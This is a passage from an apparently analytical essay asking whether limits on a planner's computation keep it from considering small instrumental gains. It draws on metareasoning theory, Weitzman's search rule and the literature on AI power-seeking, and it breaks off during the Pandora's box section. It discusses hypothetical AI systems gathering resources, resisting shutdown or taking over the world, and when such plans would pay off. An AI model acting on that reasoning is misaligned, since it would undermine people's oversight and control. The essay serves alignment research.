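# Deliberation costs, rational inattention and whether powerful planners consider small instrumental gains

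## The claim that a planner with limited computation ignores small gains

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to take many of the same intermediate steps. For example, a machine that makes paperclips and a machine that computes digits of pi would both achieve more with more electricity, more computing power and a longer working life. An *instrumental option* is a step that an agent values only because it helps reach some other goal. The *instrumental gain* is how much better the goal is served with the option than without it, after subtracting any losses from carrying the option out. Much of the worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) comes from instrumental convergence, because some steps that help with almost any goal, such as gathering resources or preventing one's own shutdown, could bring a capable machine into conflict with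 people.

One reply to that worry is that thinking takes effort. A *planner* is a system that generates possible courses of action, compares their expected results and picks one. It has to do some computation before it can tell whether an option would help. If the option would help only slightly, the gain may not justify that computation, and a sensible planner would never consider the option. This is the *deliberation-cost reply*. It fits common sense, since hardly anyone spends an hour working out how to save ten seconds. How far it answers the worry about AI is harder to judge, because the everyday version treats several distinct things as one.

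### From useful steps to pursued steps

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave instrumental convergence its standard form, building on earlier work by Steve Omohundro. He claims that certain things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The five he discusses are staying in existence, keeping one's present goals unaltered, reasoning better, having better technology and having more resources. The argument doesn't require the agent to have anything like an appetite for these things. Bostrom compares them to filing a tax return, which serves nearly everybody's purposes in a modern society although nobody has a drive to do it.

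In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates two claims in Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. *Goal Realization* is the claim that some means would increase an agent's chance of reaching its goal, for many goals and situations. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means. Bostrom asserts the first and infers the second. Thorstad thinks this inference is much harder to defend than people assume, because agents have several goals at once. Money would help him with many of his aims, he writes, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He adds that the argument for catastrophe depends on a stronger claim, *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, that agents pursue these means so far that success would permanently disempower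 humanity.

The deliberation-cost reply is a different objection to the same inference. Thorstad's bank customer has thought of the robbery but has other values that count against it. The planner in the deliberation-cost reply could have a single goal and no scruples, and still not pursue a useful means because it never got as far as noticing that the means was useful. Deliberation costs are related to a further question that Thorstad mentions but sets aside, which is whether artificial agents are well described as optimizing anything.

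Formal work on instrumental convergence mostly leaves this cost out. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, places an agent in a finite decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. A full plan for moving through the tree (a strategy) yields a lottery, that is, a probability for each outcome. Tarsney's agent maximizes expected utility, so it values a branch *t* at

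u(t) = max u(l), taken over every lottery l available in t,

and moves into whichever branch has the highest value. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals he draws its utility function at random, under conditions that favour no outcome over any other. He then proves two results about power, understood as the range of lotteries within an agent's reach. If one branch offers every lottery that another offers and some more besides, a random agent is more likely to choose the larger branch. If the larger branch extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1.

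The "max" in the formula picks out the best lottery in a branch, however large, without counting the resources needed to find it. Tarsney's proof of the second result also shows that the larger branch's advantage, though always positive, can be arbitrarily small. He starts from the best lottery in the smaller branch and shifts a small amount of probability from a worse outcome to a better one, and the larger branch is sure to contain the improved lottery. Suppose the smaller branch is worth 0.900 to the agent, the larger one is worth 0.901, and exploring the larger one uses up resources worth 0.002. An agent that explores ends with 0.899, less than the 0.900 it would have had by staying in the smaller branch.

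Tarsney connects his results to I. J. Good's theorem that free information never has negative value for an expected-utility maximizer. He acknowledges that information is almost never literally free, but defends the idealization as a useful approximation. Anyone who offers the deliberation-cost reply in effect denies that the approximation is close when gains are small.

The formal results extend beyond perfect maximizers. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, starting with an example from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man turns left, a ghost kills him. If he turns right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. If a set of values makes death the best outcome, swapping death's value with that of either fruit makes turning right best. So for each assignment that favours death, there are two that favour staying alive. They show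 that an agent that chooses at random and one controlled by a numerical setting also lean towards the larger set of outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli call these ways of choosing retargetable, because changing the parameters can move the choice from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one.

Their models don't account for the computation needed to consider an outcome, but they can help describe what would change if they did. Their example of a decision rule that is *not* retargetable always picks death, whatever the parameters. A planner that never examined the right-hand path would behave the same way, as long as the value of the fruit didn't influence where it looked. But a planner that limits its computation will usually let the stakes influence where it looks, so we can say at most that it will resemble the non-retargetable rule when the stakes are low.

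### The reply, step by step

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. A planner has finite computation, and computation that it spends on one option is not available for anything else.
2. Considering an option therefore has a cost, the *deliberation cost*, which the planner pays whether or not it ends up choosing the option.
3. A planner that uses its computation well considers an option only when it expects the resulting improvement in its choice to exceed that cost.
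4. For many goals and situations, instrumental options such as acquiring resources or resisting shutdown promise less than that.
5. So in those situations the planner does not consider them, and does not pursue them, even when they would have helped.

If the argument works, Goal Realization can be true where Goal Pursuit is false. The first two steps are hard to deny for any physical machine. The third can be stated exactly using the value of a computation, a concept from the theory of metareasoning (reasoning about which reasoning to do). Step 4 is an empirical claim about how large the relevant quantities are, and most of the disagreement ought to be about it. The last step has a gap, because a planner can take an option without considering it afresh if a stored routine includes it.

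Bostrom grants that if knowledge and intelligence require time, effort or storage, an agent may prefer to have less of them. An agent that does not expect a clever bookmaker to exploit its inconsistent beliefs may reasonably leave them inconsistent to save effort. He also gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there for life, and then digests part of its own brain. But he holds that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognize the instrumental reasons that apply to them, and he does not say how the two effects balance.

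### Plans that never come up

The reply's most persuasive example involves fetching coffee. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) lists what would have to be true before an AI system would rationally try to take over the world. Carlsmith means the list to fit milder behaviour too, such as interfering with shutdown or gathering extra resources. One condition is that the system considers a takeover plan when it searches through possible plans. Suppose someone asks you to fetch a coffee. You could, in principle, make more certain of getting it by taking over the world first. You would probably never think of this, and Carlsmith suggests that this may be partly because the plan is too bad to be worth the mental resources needed to think about it.

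Carlsmith distinguishes two cases in which an agent never considers a plan. In the first, the agent would have rejected the plan if it had come up, as with the coffee. In the second, the agent would have chosen the plan, so the omission is a mistake by the agent's own standards. His example of the second is a sociopath who feels no guilt and could profitably rob an elderly neighbour, but never thinks of it.

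The coffee case supports the deliberation-cost reply less than it seems to. Conquering the world would take enormous effort and risk to make getting coffee slightly more certain, so an agent with unlimited computation would reject the plan too. Limited computation explains why an agent never considers the plan, but not why it doesn't carry it out. Limits on computation change behaviour only if they keep the agent from considering plans it would have chosen, and Carlsmith classes the omission of such plans as a mistake.

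A defender of the reply should answer that some of these omissions are not mistakes. Someone buys a coffee at the first decent café, unaware of a slightly cheaper one two streets away. They would have gone there had they known, but finding out would have taken ten minutes of comparing menus to save twenty pence. They chose well given what they knew, and they were right not to look further. The deliberation-cost reply is the claim that a large share of instrumental options are like the cheaper café, worth choosing if they happen to come to mind but not worth searching for.

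Carlsmith's earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), discusses a different reason to expect gaps in a planner's search. He imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and plans cleverly to send electricity only to town A, against its designers' intentions, but "just doesn't consider" plans that involve gaining power over people. He allows that training might produce a habit like this, but he is wary of relying on it. It would require what he calls "a delicate dance", in which a system with an accurate model of the world consistently skips over the fact that power over people would help.

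Deliberation costs would instead remove options according to their payoff, whatever the subject. A grid controller that economizes on thought would overlook a harmless trick for saving a few watts as readily as a minor seizure of computing power, and it would stop overlooking either one once the payoff rose. Carlsmith's discussion of an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel supports this. People rarely consider murder as a means to their ends. Carlsmith attributes this to the fact that murder seldom serves a person's ends, all things considered, so a policy of not thinking about it makes sense. If murder consistently served their ends, he expects people would consider it much more often. Likewise, any safety that comes from deliberation costs would last only while the payoff from harmful options stayed small.

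### Thirty-two paperclips

The hardest case for this reply is an agent that Bostrom describes in a footnote, whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After the agent makes them, there is still some chance that it miscounted or that a paperclip fails to meet the specification, so it uses extra resources to test them repeatedly. Each test brings a smaller benefit than the one before. If the agent starts out 99.9% sure and each test removes half of the remaining doubt, the first test raises its confidence by 0.05 percentage points and the second by 0.025, and the gains never reach zero. Bostrom concludes that the agent would go on testing, and acquiring resources for more tests, so long as no alternative action had a higher expected utility.

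Jason Crawford, who writes about technological progress, objects that such effort has a terrible return on investment. He argues that nobody needs a paperclip machine to verify its paperclips over and over, and nobody would profit from building one that does. The AI systems people have economic reasons to build, in his view, are ones that understand ideas such as return on investment.

This is a reasonable forecast of what companies will try to build, but it doesn't refute Bostrom's footnote, which already specifies that the agent tests without end if doing so has no relevant cost *to the agent*. Endless testing gives the factory owner a poor return because the owner has better uses for the same resources, whereas an agent that cares only about 32 paperclips has no better use for them. Crawford's objection therefore depends on builders getting the owner's costs into the agent's goal, or at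 least into whatever governs its choices. His argument gives them a motive to do this but doesn't show that they will succeed.

Carlsmith discusses a version of the case in which the agent takes over the world to check and recheck a single paperclip. He remarks that its silliness shows that Bostrom must be imagining a takeover with almost no downside for the agent. The plan loses its appeal, he argues, if the attempt has even a 1% chance of ending with the agent shut down and the paperclip destroyed. He is right, because an agent that is already 99.9% sure of its paperclip would be trading that for 99% at best.

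Crawford's objection is about the resources an action uses and Carlsmith's is about the danger of taking it, so neither concerns deliberation costs. Those costs hardly affect Bostrom's agent, because it has already thought of testing and a second test takes no more ingenuity than the first. It has also finished making its paperclips, so it has no better use for its computation.

### What the reply can and cannot cover

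How hard an option is to consider is separate from how hard it is to carry out, and examples in this area mix the two. Carlsmith, explaining in his earlier report why people do not look especially power-hungry, points out that it makes little sense for most of us to devote ourselves to starting a billion-dollar company, although most of us would cross the road to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Everyone already knows that both options exist, but starting the company takes years of work with poor odds, while picking up the cheque takes a short walk. To turn this into an example about deliberation, suppose that the cheque belongs to anyone who can work out, from ten thousand pages of tax law, that they are entitled to it. Collecting it still takes only a short walk, but few people will do so, and most of those who miss out will never learn that they did.

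A *known gain* is one that the planner already believes an option has, and an *unfound gain* is one that it would discover only by thinking further. The deliberation-cost reply covers only unfound gains. With a known gain, the planner has already done the thinking, or someone else has done it and passed on the result, so ignoring the option saves almost no computation. If the option also takes little effort to carry out, even a tiny known gain is worth taking, just as people don't need to study their electricity bill before switching off the light when they leave a room.

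Arguments for instrumental convergence tend to blur the difference between being able to recognize something and actually recognizing it. Carlsmith's earlier report relies on roughly the prediction that we should expect a system to seek power if it is planning towards a problematic goal, seeking power would promote that goal, and the models it uses in planning put it "in a position to recognize this". But a system can be in a position to recognize something and still miss it, as when a chess player studies the board for a minute without seeing a winning move. Carlsmith says this part of his argument is one of the more likely places for his abstractions to mislead.

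The distinction also creates a problem for the reply. To ignore an unfound gain *because it is small*, the planner must estimate its size before looking. It has to rely on a rule about the type of option, such as "schemes for acquiring more computers rarely help with errands like this one". Such a rule can be wrong in a particular case, and the planner cannot check without doing the computation the rule was meant to save. This is why steps 3 and 4 refer to what the planner expects and how promising the options look. The planner may skip an option with a large gain because it resembles options with small ones, or examine an option that is not worth the computation.

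"Small" is also ambiguous. It can mean a small share of the goal, or small compared with the cost of the computation needed to find the gain. If an errand is worth £3 and a minute of planning costs 50p, a trick that improves the result by 10% is worth 30p, which is less than the cost of a minute's planning. If the task is running a business worth £10 billion and planning costs £500 a minute, a trick that improves the result by one part in a hundred thousand is worth £100,000. That would pay for more than three hours of planning, even though the gain is ten thousand times smaller as a share of the goal. The deliberation-cost reply depends on the second meaning, but people who find it obvious are often thinking of the first, in which an agent that is 99.9% sure of success has "almost nothing" left to gain.

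So the reply depends on how much money, time or other thinking the planner must give up to consider a small gain, and common sense offers little guidance on that. Bostrom argues that as technology matures, resources would become so easy to acquire that even marginal gains from them would be worth having. The same question arises for computation, since an option that isn't worth a minute's thought today may be worth considering if that thought takes a hundredth of the resources. It also matters how often the planner has to deliberate, since a person who works out a tax rule once can collect the cheque every year.

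## How to price one more step of thinking

Step 3 of the deliberation-cost reply requires a planner to estimate how much some thinking would help before doing it. The standard theory of metareasoning, which covers what to think about and when to stop, offers a way to do this. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out the theory in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991).

### The value of a computation

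The theory describes a planner by its *belief state*, the probabilities it currently assigns to everything relevant to its choice. A *computation* is an internal step, such as simulating how a plan would turn out, that may change the belief state but has no other effect on the world. U(b) is the expected utility of the action that looks best in belief state b.

Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, restate Russell and Wefald's central quantity in these terms. The *value of computation* is the expected improvement in the planner's decision if it performs a computation c and then continues in the best way, minus the cost of all the computing involved:

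VOC(c, b) = E[U(B)] − U(b) − E[total cost of computing],

where B is the belief state in which the planner finally stops. The planner performs whichever computation has the highest value. When no computation has a positive value, it stops and takes the action that looks best.

U(b) depends only on the best-looking action, so a computation is worth something only if it might change which action looks best. Someone who would go to the nearer café whatever was on the menus gains nothing by reading them. The expectations use the planner's own probabilities, so the planner has to predict how likely each result of a computation is before performing it.

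The idea goes back to the 1960s. I. J. Good, whose theorem about free information Tarsney relies on, proposed in 1968 that chess programs should use it to control their search. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, gave it a more general form, the *metalevel Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process models a series of choices by listing the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, the chances of moving from one state to another, and the rewards. In the metalevel version, a state is the list of results that the planner's computations have produced so far. The actions are the computations themselves, plus the action of stopping. Each computation brings a reward of −c, and stopping brings the expected utility of the action that then looks best. A policy for thinking is therefore worth

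V = E[max μ_i − cN],

where N is the number of computations performed and μ_i is the expected utility of action i when the planner stops. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) applies the same formalism to reasoning by language models.

Hay and colleagues prove that, under the best policy, the expected number of computations is at most the *value of perfect information* divided by c, the cost of one computation. The value of perfect information is how much better the planner would do, on average, if it learned the true value of every action before choosing. In one of their examples, one action succeeds half the time and a rival succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. There is a one-half chance that the rival is better by one sixth, so perfect information is worth one twelfth. If a simulation costs 0.001, the planner should run no more than about 83 on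 average. It can run more than any fixed number in a single case, because successes and failures may keep cancelling out, but very long runs are extremely unlikely.

The bound also implies that the planner should not start thinking if every computation costs more than perfect information is worth. This is the most important case for the deliberation-cost reply.

### Two options with the same expected gain

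Suppose a planner has a workable plan and one alternative, whose net gain over that plan it doesn't know. Its beliefs about the gain follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A single evaluation would reveal the gain exactly. With μ = −1 the planner expects the option to make things worse, so if it doesn't evaluate the option it will keep its plan and gain nothing. If it does evaluate the option, it will switch whenever the gain turns out to be positive. The evaluation is therefore worth the average of the positive part of the gain, which is

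σφ(μ/σ) + μΦ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of it.

If σ = 2, the evaluation is worth 2 × 0.352 − 0.309, or about 0.396. The option has a 31% chance of being better than the plan, and the average gain when it is better is 1.28. If σ = 0.5, the evaluation is worth about 0.004, because the option is better just 2.3% of the time, and then by about 0.19. If an evaluation reduces the planner's payoff by 0.05, the planner should examine the option when σ = 2 and ignore it when σ = 0.5, although the option's expected gain is −1 in both cases.

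When μ is positive, the planner would take the option without evaluating it. Evaluation then adds only the chance of avoiding a mistake, so we subtract μ from the formula. The values are symmetrical, so an expected gain of +1 justifies the same amount of thought as an expected gain of −1. The table adds three options with smaller expected gains.

| Expected net gain (μ) | Uncertainty (σ) | Chance that the option beats the plan | Value of a full evaluation | Choice without evaluation |
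|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 31% | 0.396 | keep the plan |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 | keep the plan |
| −0.1 | 0.05 | 2.3% | 0.0004 | keep the plan |
| +0.1 | 0.05 | 97.7% | 0.0004 | take the option |
| +0.1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | take the option |

The option with an expected gain of −1 and σ = 2 justifies over 900 times as much thought as the one with an expected gain of −0.1. Although it is ten times further from breaking even, it has a realistic chance of being much better than the plan.

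It therefore isn't enough for the deliberation-cost reply to show that instrumental options, such as schemes for acquiring computing power, would on average do nothing for an errand. The planner must also be fairly sure that the scheme in front of it is no exception. A defender can argue that a capable planner knows a lot about errands and has good grounds for a small σ. A critic can answer that a planner should be uncertain about a scheme nobody has tried before. The formula doesn't settle this, but it shows that the argument has to be about the spread of possible gains as well as their average.

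The formula also scales with the stakes: multiplying both μ and σ by a thousand multiplies the value of the evaluation by a thousand.

### Not worth thinking about, but worth doing

In the last row of the table, the planner knows the gain exactly. Thinking more about the option has no value, because no result could change the choice. A planner with no worthwhile computations left takes the action that looks best. This option looks better than the plan by 0.1, so the planner takes it immediately.

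Hay and colleagues' example has the same structure. One action is known to succeed half the time, so simulating it "gains nothing", yet the planner chooses it whenever the other action looks worse. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, note that evaluation is irrelevant if no option's value is uncertain.

In ordinary speech, "not worth thinking about" often means that we should leave something alone. In metareasoning it means only that more thought isn't worthwhile, perhaps usually because the answer is already clear. The deliberation-cost reply therefore applies only to gains the planner hasn't already found.

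Deliberation costs can even favour a small gain. In the fourth row of the table, the option has a 2.3% chance of making things worse. Checking for this is worth 0.0004, so a planner whose deliberation cost is 0.001 per check will take the option unchecked. The cost makes this planner less careful, but no less likely to pursue the gain.

### When one step alone is worthless

Working out the value of a computation exactly means working out what the planner would do after every possible result, including which further computations it would perform. Russell and Wefald's shortcut is the *myopic approximation*, which prices each computation as if it were the last:

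VOC₁(c, b) = E[U(b′)] − U(b) − cost(c),

where b′ is the belief state after c alone. Callaway and colleagues point out that this gives the right answer when every additional computation brings less improvement than the one before, but recommends too little thinking otherwise.

Their example is an emergency manager who must decide whether to evacuate a city as a tornado approaches. In the version they simulate, evacuating a city costs 1 and failing to evacuate one that is badly hit costs 20, so she should evacuate whenever the probability of serious damage is above 5%. Before she runs any weather simulations, the probability is 10%. If one simulation predicts no serious damage, the probability falls to 5%, and staying put has an expected cost of 20 × 0.05 = 1, the same as evacuating. If it predicts serious damage, the probability rises to 55%, and she evacuates. Neither result lets her do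 better than evacuating immediately, so a single simulation has no value.

A second reassuring simulation would bring the probability down to 3.3%. Staying put would then have an expected cost of 0.67, which is 0.33 less than evacuating. The chance that both simulations are reassuring is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%, so running one simulation, and then another if the first is reassuring, saves about 0.285 on average before counting the cost of the simulations. If each simulation costs 0.1, this policy costs 0.19 on average and is worth following. A myopic planner considers only the first simulation, which would cost 0.1 and gain nothing by itself, so it evacuates the city without running any.

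The number of steps available can also change which step to take first. Conitzer and Sandholm describe a robot at the edge of a gap that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Going down a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1, walking away is worth 0, and a wrong guess destroys the robot. If there is time for one test, the robot should check whether it is inside a building, since being inside would prove that the gap is a staircase. This gives an expected utility of 1/3. If there is time for two tests, it should first drop something into the gap and listen for it to land. That test can never identify the gap by itself, but its result determines which test the robot should run next, and the expected utility rises to 5/12.

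Many instrumental options require a similar series of findings. Using a spare server helps with a task only if there is one, the planner can access it, and the task will run on it. Learning that the server exists may still leave the option looking worse than the current plan. In that case, a myopic planner would never check for one, even if investigating all three conditions would be worthwhile.

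Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the myopic rule recommends more thinking, the best policy also continues to think. A myopic planner can therefore stop too soon but never too late. This gives the deliberation-cost reply some support as a prediction about simple planners, but weakens it as a claim about rational ones, because the myopic planner overlooks options it would have benefited from examining. We should expect planners that manage their own thinking better to overlook fewer such options.

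### Thinking about what to think about

A planner that follows Russell and Wefald's rule must estimate the value of each computation it could perform, and those estimates also take computation. It could first work out whether the estimates are worth making, but that would take still more. Similarly, someone who wonders whether to spend ten minutes comparing menus could spend another five deciding whether to do so, and two more deciding whether those five were well spent.

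In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin and colleagues (2015) model an agent that, at each moment, either runs its planning algorithm a little longer or acts on the algorithm's latest recommendation. They prove that choosing optimally between the two is at most polynomially harder than solving the original planning problem, which means roughly that the extra work grows at a manageable rate. Still, they conclude that optimal metareasoning is "utterly impractical". Setting up the metareasoning problem may require running the planning algorithm until it finishes, and by then the agent has already done all the thinking it was trying to limit. The agent must also decide how to divide its time between planning and metareasoning, which is another metareasoning problem and leads to an infinite regress.

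Conitzer and Sandholm show that rationing thought can be hard even without this regress. They imagine a newspaper company that has until 5 a.m. to plan delivery routes in three cities. An algorithm improves each city's routes the longer it runs, and the company knows in advance how much every hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5, for instance by dividing the time between two of the cities. With six, it can save 4 by spending them all on the third. The best use of the first hour therefore depends on whether there will be a sixth. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this allocation problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

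They also prove that deciding which of several options to evaluate first is NP-hard, even when the planner can evaluate each option only once and every option's value is −1, 0 or 1. Choosing the best sequence of tests in problems like the robot's is thought to be even harder.

These results concern the worst cases, and Conitzer and Sandholm say they don't intend them as an argument against metareasoning. The newspaper's problem becomes easy if the returns to thinking diminish steadily. The proofs also assume a fixed budget of thinking time, and Conitzer and Sandholm leave the case where each step has a cost, which the deliberation-cost reply describes, to future research. But metareasoning is also hard in practice. Callaway and colleagues calculated the best thinking policy for planning problems with up to 15 states, and estimated that the next size up, with 31, would take well over six hours.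 *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024), which develops methods for larger problems, reports that most recent studies still use approximate solutions or small problems.

So step 3 of the reply describes an ideal that real planners can only approximate. That doesn't refute the reply, but to deduce what a particular planner will overlook, we need to know which shortcuts it uses as well as the resources its computation takes.

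### Judging the whole program

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid the regress by changing what they evaluate. A perfectly rational agent always takes the best action, which no physical machine can manage in a complicated environment, because working out the best action takes time. An agent with *metalevel rationality* chooses the best combination of computation and action for each decision, but the choice itself takes time, and is often harder than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian instead ask which *program* would do best on a given machine in a given range of environments:

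l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over every program l that can run on M,

where M is the machine and V is the expected utility of running l on it across the environments E. They call an agent that runs such a program *bounded-optimal*.

A chess computer with limited memory can hold only finitely many programs, and under tournament conditions at least one of them must have the highest expected score. A program that wastes time deciding what to think about loses games on the clock. Its score already reflects those losses, so there is no further level of reasoning to account for.

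A bounded-optimal program may do no metareasoning of its own, because its designer has already weighed time against accuracy. Russell and Subramanian use the example of a machine that reads addresses and sorts mail. They prove that if every second of delay lowers utility by a fixed amount c, the best program runs the one reading procedure with the highest quality after subtracting c for each second it takes. Suppose one procedure has a quality of 0.80 and takes one second, while another has a quality of 0.95 and takes four. If c is 0.1, the quick procedure wins, by 0.70 to 0.55. The machine then uses it on every letter, including smudged ones on which more time would have been worthwhile.

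Judging whole programs makes the deliberation-cost reply less predictable. Imagine that a planner can check, at the start of any task, whether extra computing power is available. Checking lowers its payoff by 1. The check leads to a gain of 50 on only one task in twenty, and the planner can't tell beforehand which tasks those are. The check is worth 2.5 per task on average, so the best program performs it every time, including on the 19 tasks out of 20 that get no benefit. If only one task in a hundred offered the gain, the check would be worth 0.5 on average, so the best program would never perform it and would miss the gain of 50 whenever it was available. How readily the best program looks for instrumental options therefore depends on the whole range of tasks it was designed or trained for, and examining a single task can be misleading.

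Someone still has to find the best program. Russell and Subramanian do this only for simple designs, and they expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve when there are many more programs to choose from. They think learning will play a large part in discovering good programs.

### How well approximate pricing works

Lin and colleagues tested a myopic method on a 100-by-100 grid, where an agent had to reach a target while winds pushed it around. The agent began with a crude rule of thumb and could improve its route, at a cost, before moving on. The method estimated the benefit of more planning from how much the last round had helped. In the simplest version of the task, the crude rule cost about ten times as much as the best possible route. The method beat every fixed schedule of thinking that the researchers tried, including those tuned to the task. In another version, thinking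 cost about ten times as much at the starting square as elsewhere, and the agent sensibly moved on after one compulsory round of planning.

It did much worse when the wind kept blowing while the agent thought. In one version of the task, winds almost everywhere pushed the agent away from the target, so the best policy was to think very little. The agent sometimes kept thinking until it was somewhere hard to recover from. Adding a row of helpful winds, which gave it a way back, improved the results considerably. The value of another step of thinking therefore depended partly on what happened to the agent in the meantime. Lin and colleagues also tried to correct the myopic error by predicting several rounds of thinking ahead, but the inaccuracies in each prediction accumulated and the agent performed poorly.

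Callaway and colleagues had more success by learning to estimate the net value of computations. Before subtracting its cost, the true value of a computation lies between its myopic value and the value of perfect information, as long as more thinking never makes decisions worse on average. Their method mixes these quantities, subtracts a cost, and finds the weights that work best by trial and error. When the planner had to choose among two to five uncertain options, the method achieved 99.1% of the best possible score. It scored 0.654, compared with 0.60 for the myopic rule and 0.20 for thinking as long as possible. When planning a series of moves, it scored 0.392 per move and the myopic rule scored 0.307, while thinking as long as possible lost 1.74.

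Never stopping to act was therefore far worse than stopping too soon. But the myopic rule fell furthest behind when the cost of computation was low. In a simpler problem of when to stop gathering evidence, the myopic value predicted the true value of a computation perfectly when each computation cost 0.1 or more. At a cost of 0.001, a good prediction had to give more weight to the value of perfect information than to the myopic value.

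The regress also mattered little in their evacuation problem. Choosing which city to simulate next took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while the simulation itself took 15 minutes to 16 hours. Even when the researchers assumed a much slower choice, choosing used up at most one simulation's worth of time in a day. These figures leave out the time spent learning the weights beforehand, and learning them is worthwhile only if the planner will face many similar problems. The results also come from small artificial tasks with a known list of possible computations, whereas an agent looking for unfamiliar instrumental options would have no such list.

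Hay and colleagues tested the idea on a program that plays Go by simulating thousands of games before each move. Their version stopped simulating when another simulation seemed worth too little, and saved the unused ones for later moves. On a small board, with a basic allowance of 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against the original. Running a simulation here means giving up the help it would have provided on a later move. Much of a planner's deliberation cost is of this kind, so it depends on what else the planner has to think about.

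### Ignoring options without examining them

A planner can sometimes know that an unfound gain is small without looking for it, and the deliberation-cost reply is most secure in these cases. The value of perfect information sets the limit, because no option can add more than the difference between the planner's present prospects and the best possible outcome. Take the earlier case of a £3 errand with planning at 50p a minute. If the planner is already 98% sure of completing the errand, all the options it hasn't thought of can add at most 6p in total. It can therefore ignore them all, including any scheme for gathering resources, without estimating the value of any of them.

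A goal's ceiling can show that more planning isn't worth its price only if the planner is already so close to the ceiling that the remaining gain is smaller than that price. With £10 billion at stake and planning at £500 a minute, a planner that is 99.9% sure of success could still raise its expected payoff by up to £10 million, enough to pay for nearly two weeks of planning. If the goal is to make as much money as possible, there may be no ceiling close enough to rule out more planning.

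Away from a ceiling, the reply depends on the planner's beliefs about options it hasn't examined. To predict that the planner will ignore those options, one has to argue that its beliefs assign little probability to a large gain. Those beliefs can also be wrong. If the planner uses σ = 0.5 in the earlier example when the evidence supports σ = 2, it will value an evaluation at 0.004 when it is worth about 0.396, and pass over an option it had good reason to examine. Correcting this error would make the planner more interested in instrumental options, while a planner that had been too optimistic about them would become less interested after correction.

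In most of the calculations so far, the planner has only one alternative to its current plan. In practice it has many unexamined options and limited time to examine them, and what it finds in one affects whether the next is worth examining.

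## Which options get looked at, and in what order

A planner with many unexamined options needs a way to choose which one to examine next and a rule for when to stop. The economist Herbert Simon gave an early answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he wanted to replace economic theory's perfectly informed chooser with one that has limited information and computing capacity. His agent *satisfices*, meaning it sets a standard for what is good enough, looks at options one after another, and takes the first that meets the standard. For example, someone looking for a flat might settle on two bedrooms for under £1,200 a month and sign for the first place that qualifies.

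In George Stigler's 1961 theory of search, a buyer collects price quotes until one more would save less, on average, than it costs to get. If prices are spread evenly from £100 to £200, the lowest quote averages £150 from one shop, £133 from two, £125 from three and £120 from four. At £6 a visit, the buyer should try three shops, because a fourth would save only £5.

Neither idea helps much when the options differ. Stigler's buyer has no reason to visit one shop before another, and the flat hunter views flats in whatever order they turn up. A planner that could tidy up its code, rent another server or attempt something far more ambitious has to decide which to consider first.

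### Weitzman's rule

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves the problem of which options to examine and in what order. A searcher called Pandora faces several closed boxes, each containing a reward of unknown size. She knows how likely each possible reward is in each box and what each box costs to open. The boxes are independent, so opening one gives her no information about the others. She can stop whenever she likes, and then keeps the single best reward she has found, or a fallback reward that was available from the start.

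Pandora could in principle work out the best policy by considering every combination of open and closed boxes, but with more than a few boxes the calculation becomes unmanageable. Weitzman proved that she doesn't need to. She can give each box a single number, its *reservation value* z (he calls it the reservation price), which solves

c = E[max(x − z, 0)],

where c is the cost of opening the box and x is the reward inside. Suppose Pandora already holds a reward worth exactly z, and only this box is left. Opening it would then improve her position, on average, by exactly as much as it costs. If she holds less than z she should open it, and if she holds more she should leave it closed.

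The best policy has two parts:

1. If she opens another box, it should be the closed box with the highest reservation value.
2. She should stop when the best reward she has found is higher than the reservation value of every closed box.

A box's reservation value depends only on what that box might contain and the cost of opening it, so Pandora can calculate it without considering the other boxes. This makes the rule far easier to apply than most of the metareasoning in the previous section, where the value of a computation depended on everything the planner might do next.

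Take an option that pays g with probability p and otherwise nothing. The equation becomes c = p(g − z), so

z = g − c/p,

as long as the result is positive. With g = 1, p = 0.1 and c = 0.05, the reservation value is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. An option that certainly pays 0.1 and costs the same to inspect has a reservation value of 0.05. Both have an expected payoff of 0.1, but the long shot's reservation value is ten times higher. If the cost rises to 0.2, both reservation values fall to −0.1, which is below a fallback of zero, and the planner inspects neither.

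The planner should inspect the long shot first. Suppose each inspection costs 0.05. A planner that starts with the long shot has a 10% chance of finding 1, in which case it stops. Otherwise it also inspects the sure gain and collects 0.1. Its average payoff after costs is 0.095. A planner that starts with the sure gain still wants to inspect the long shot afterwards, so it always makes both inspections and averages 0.09. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, similarly explains that inspecting the safe-looking box first is wasteful if the searcher will open the risky one whatever the safe one contains.

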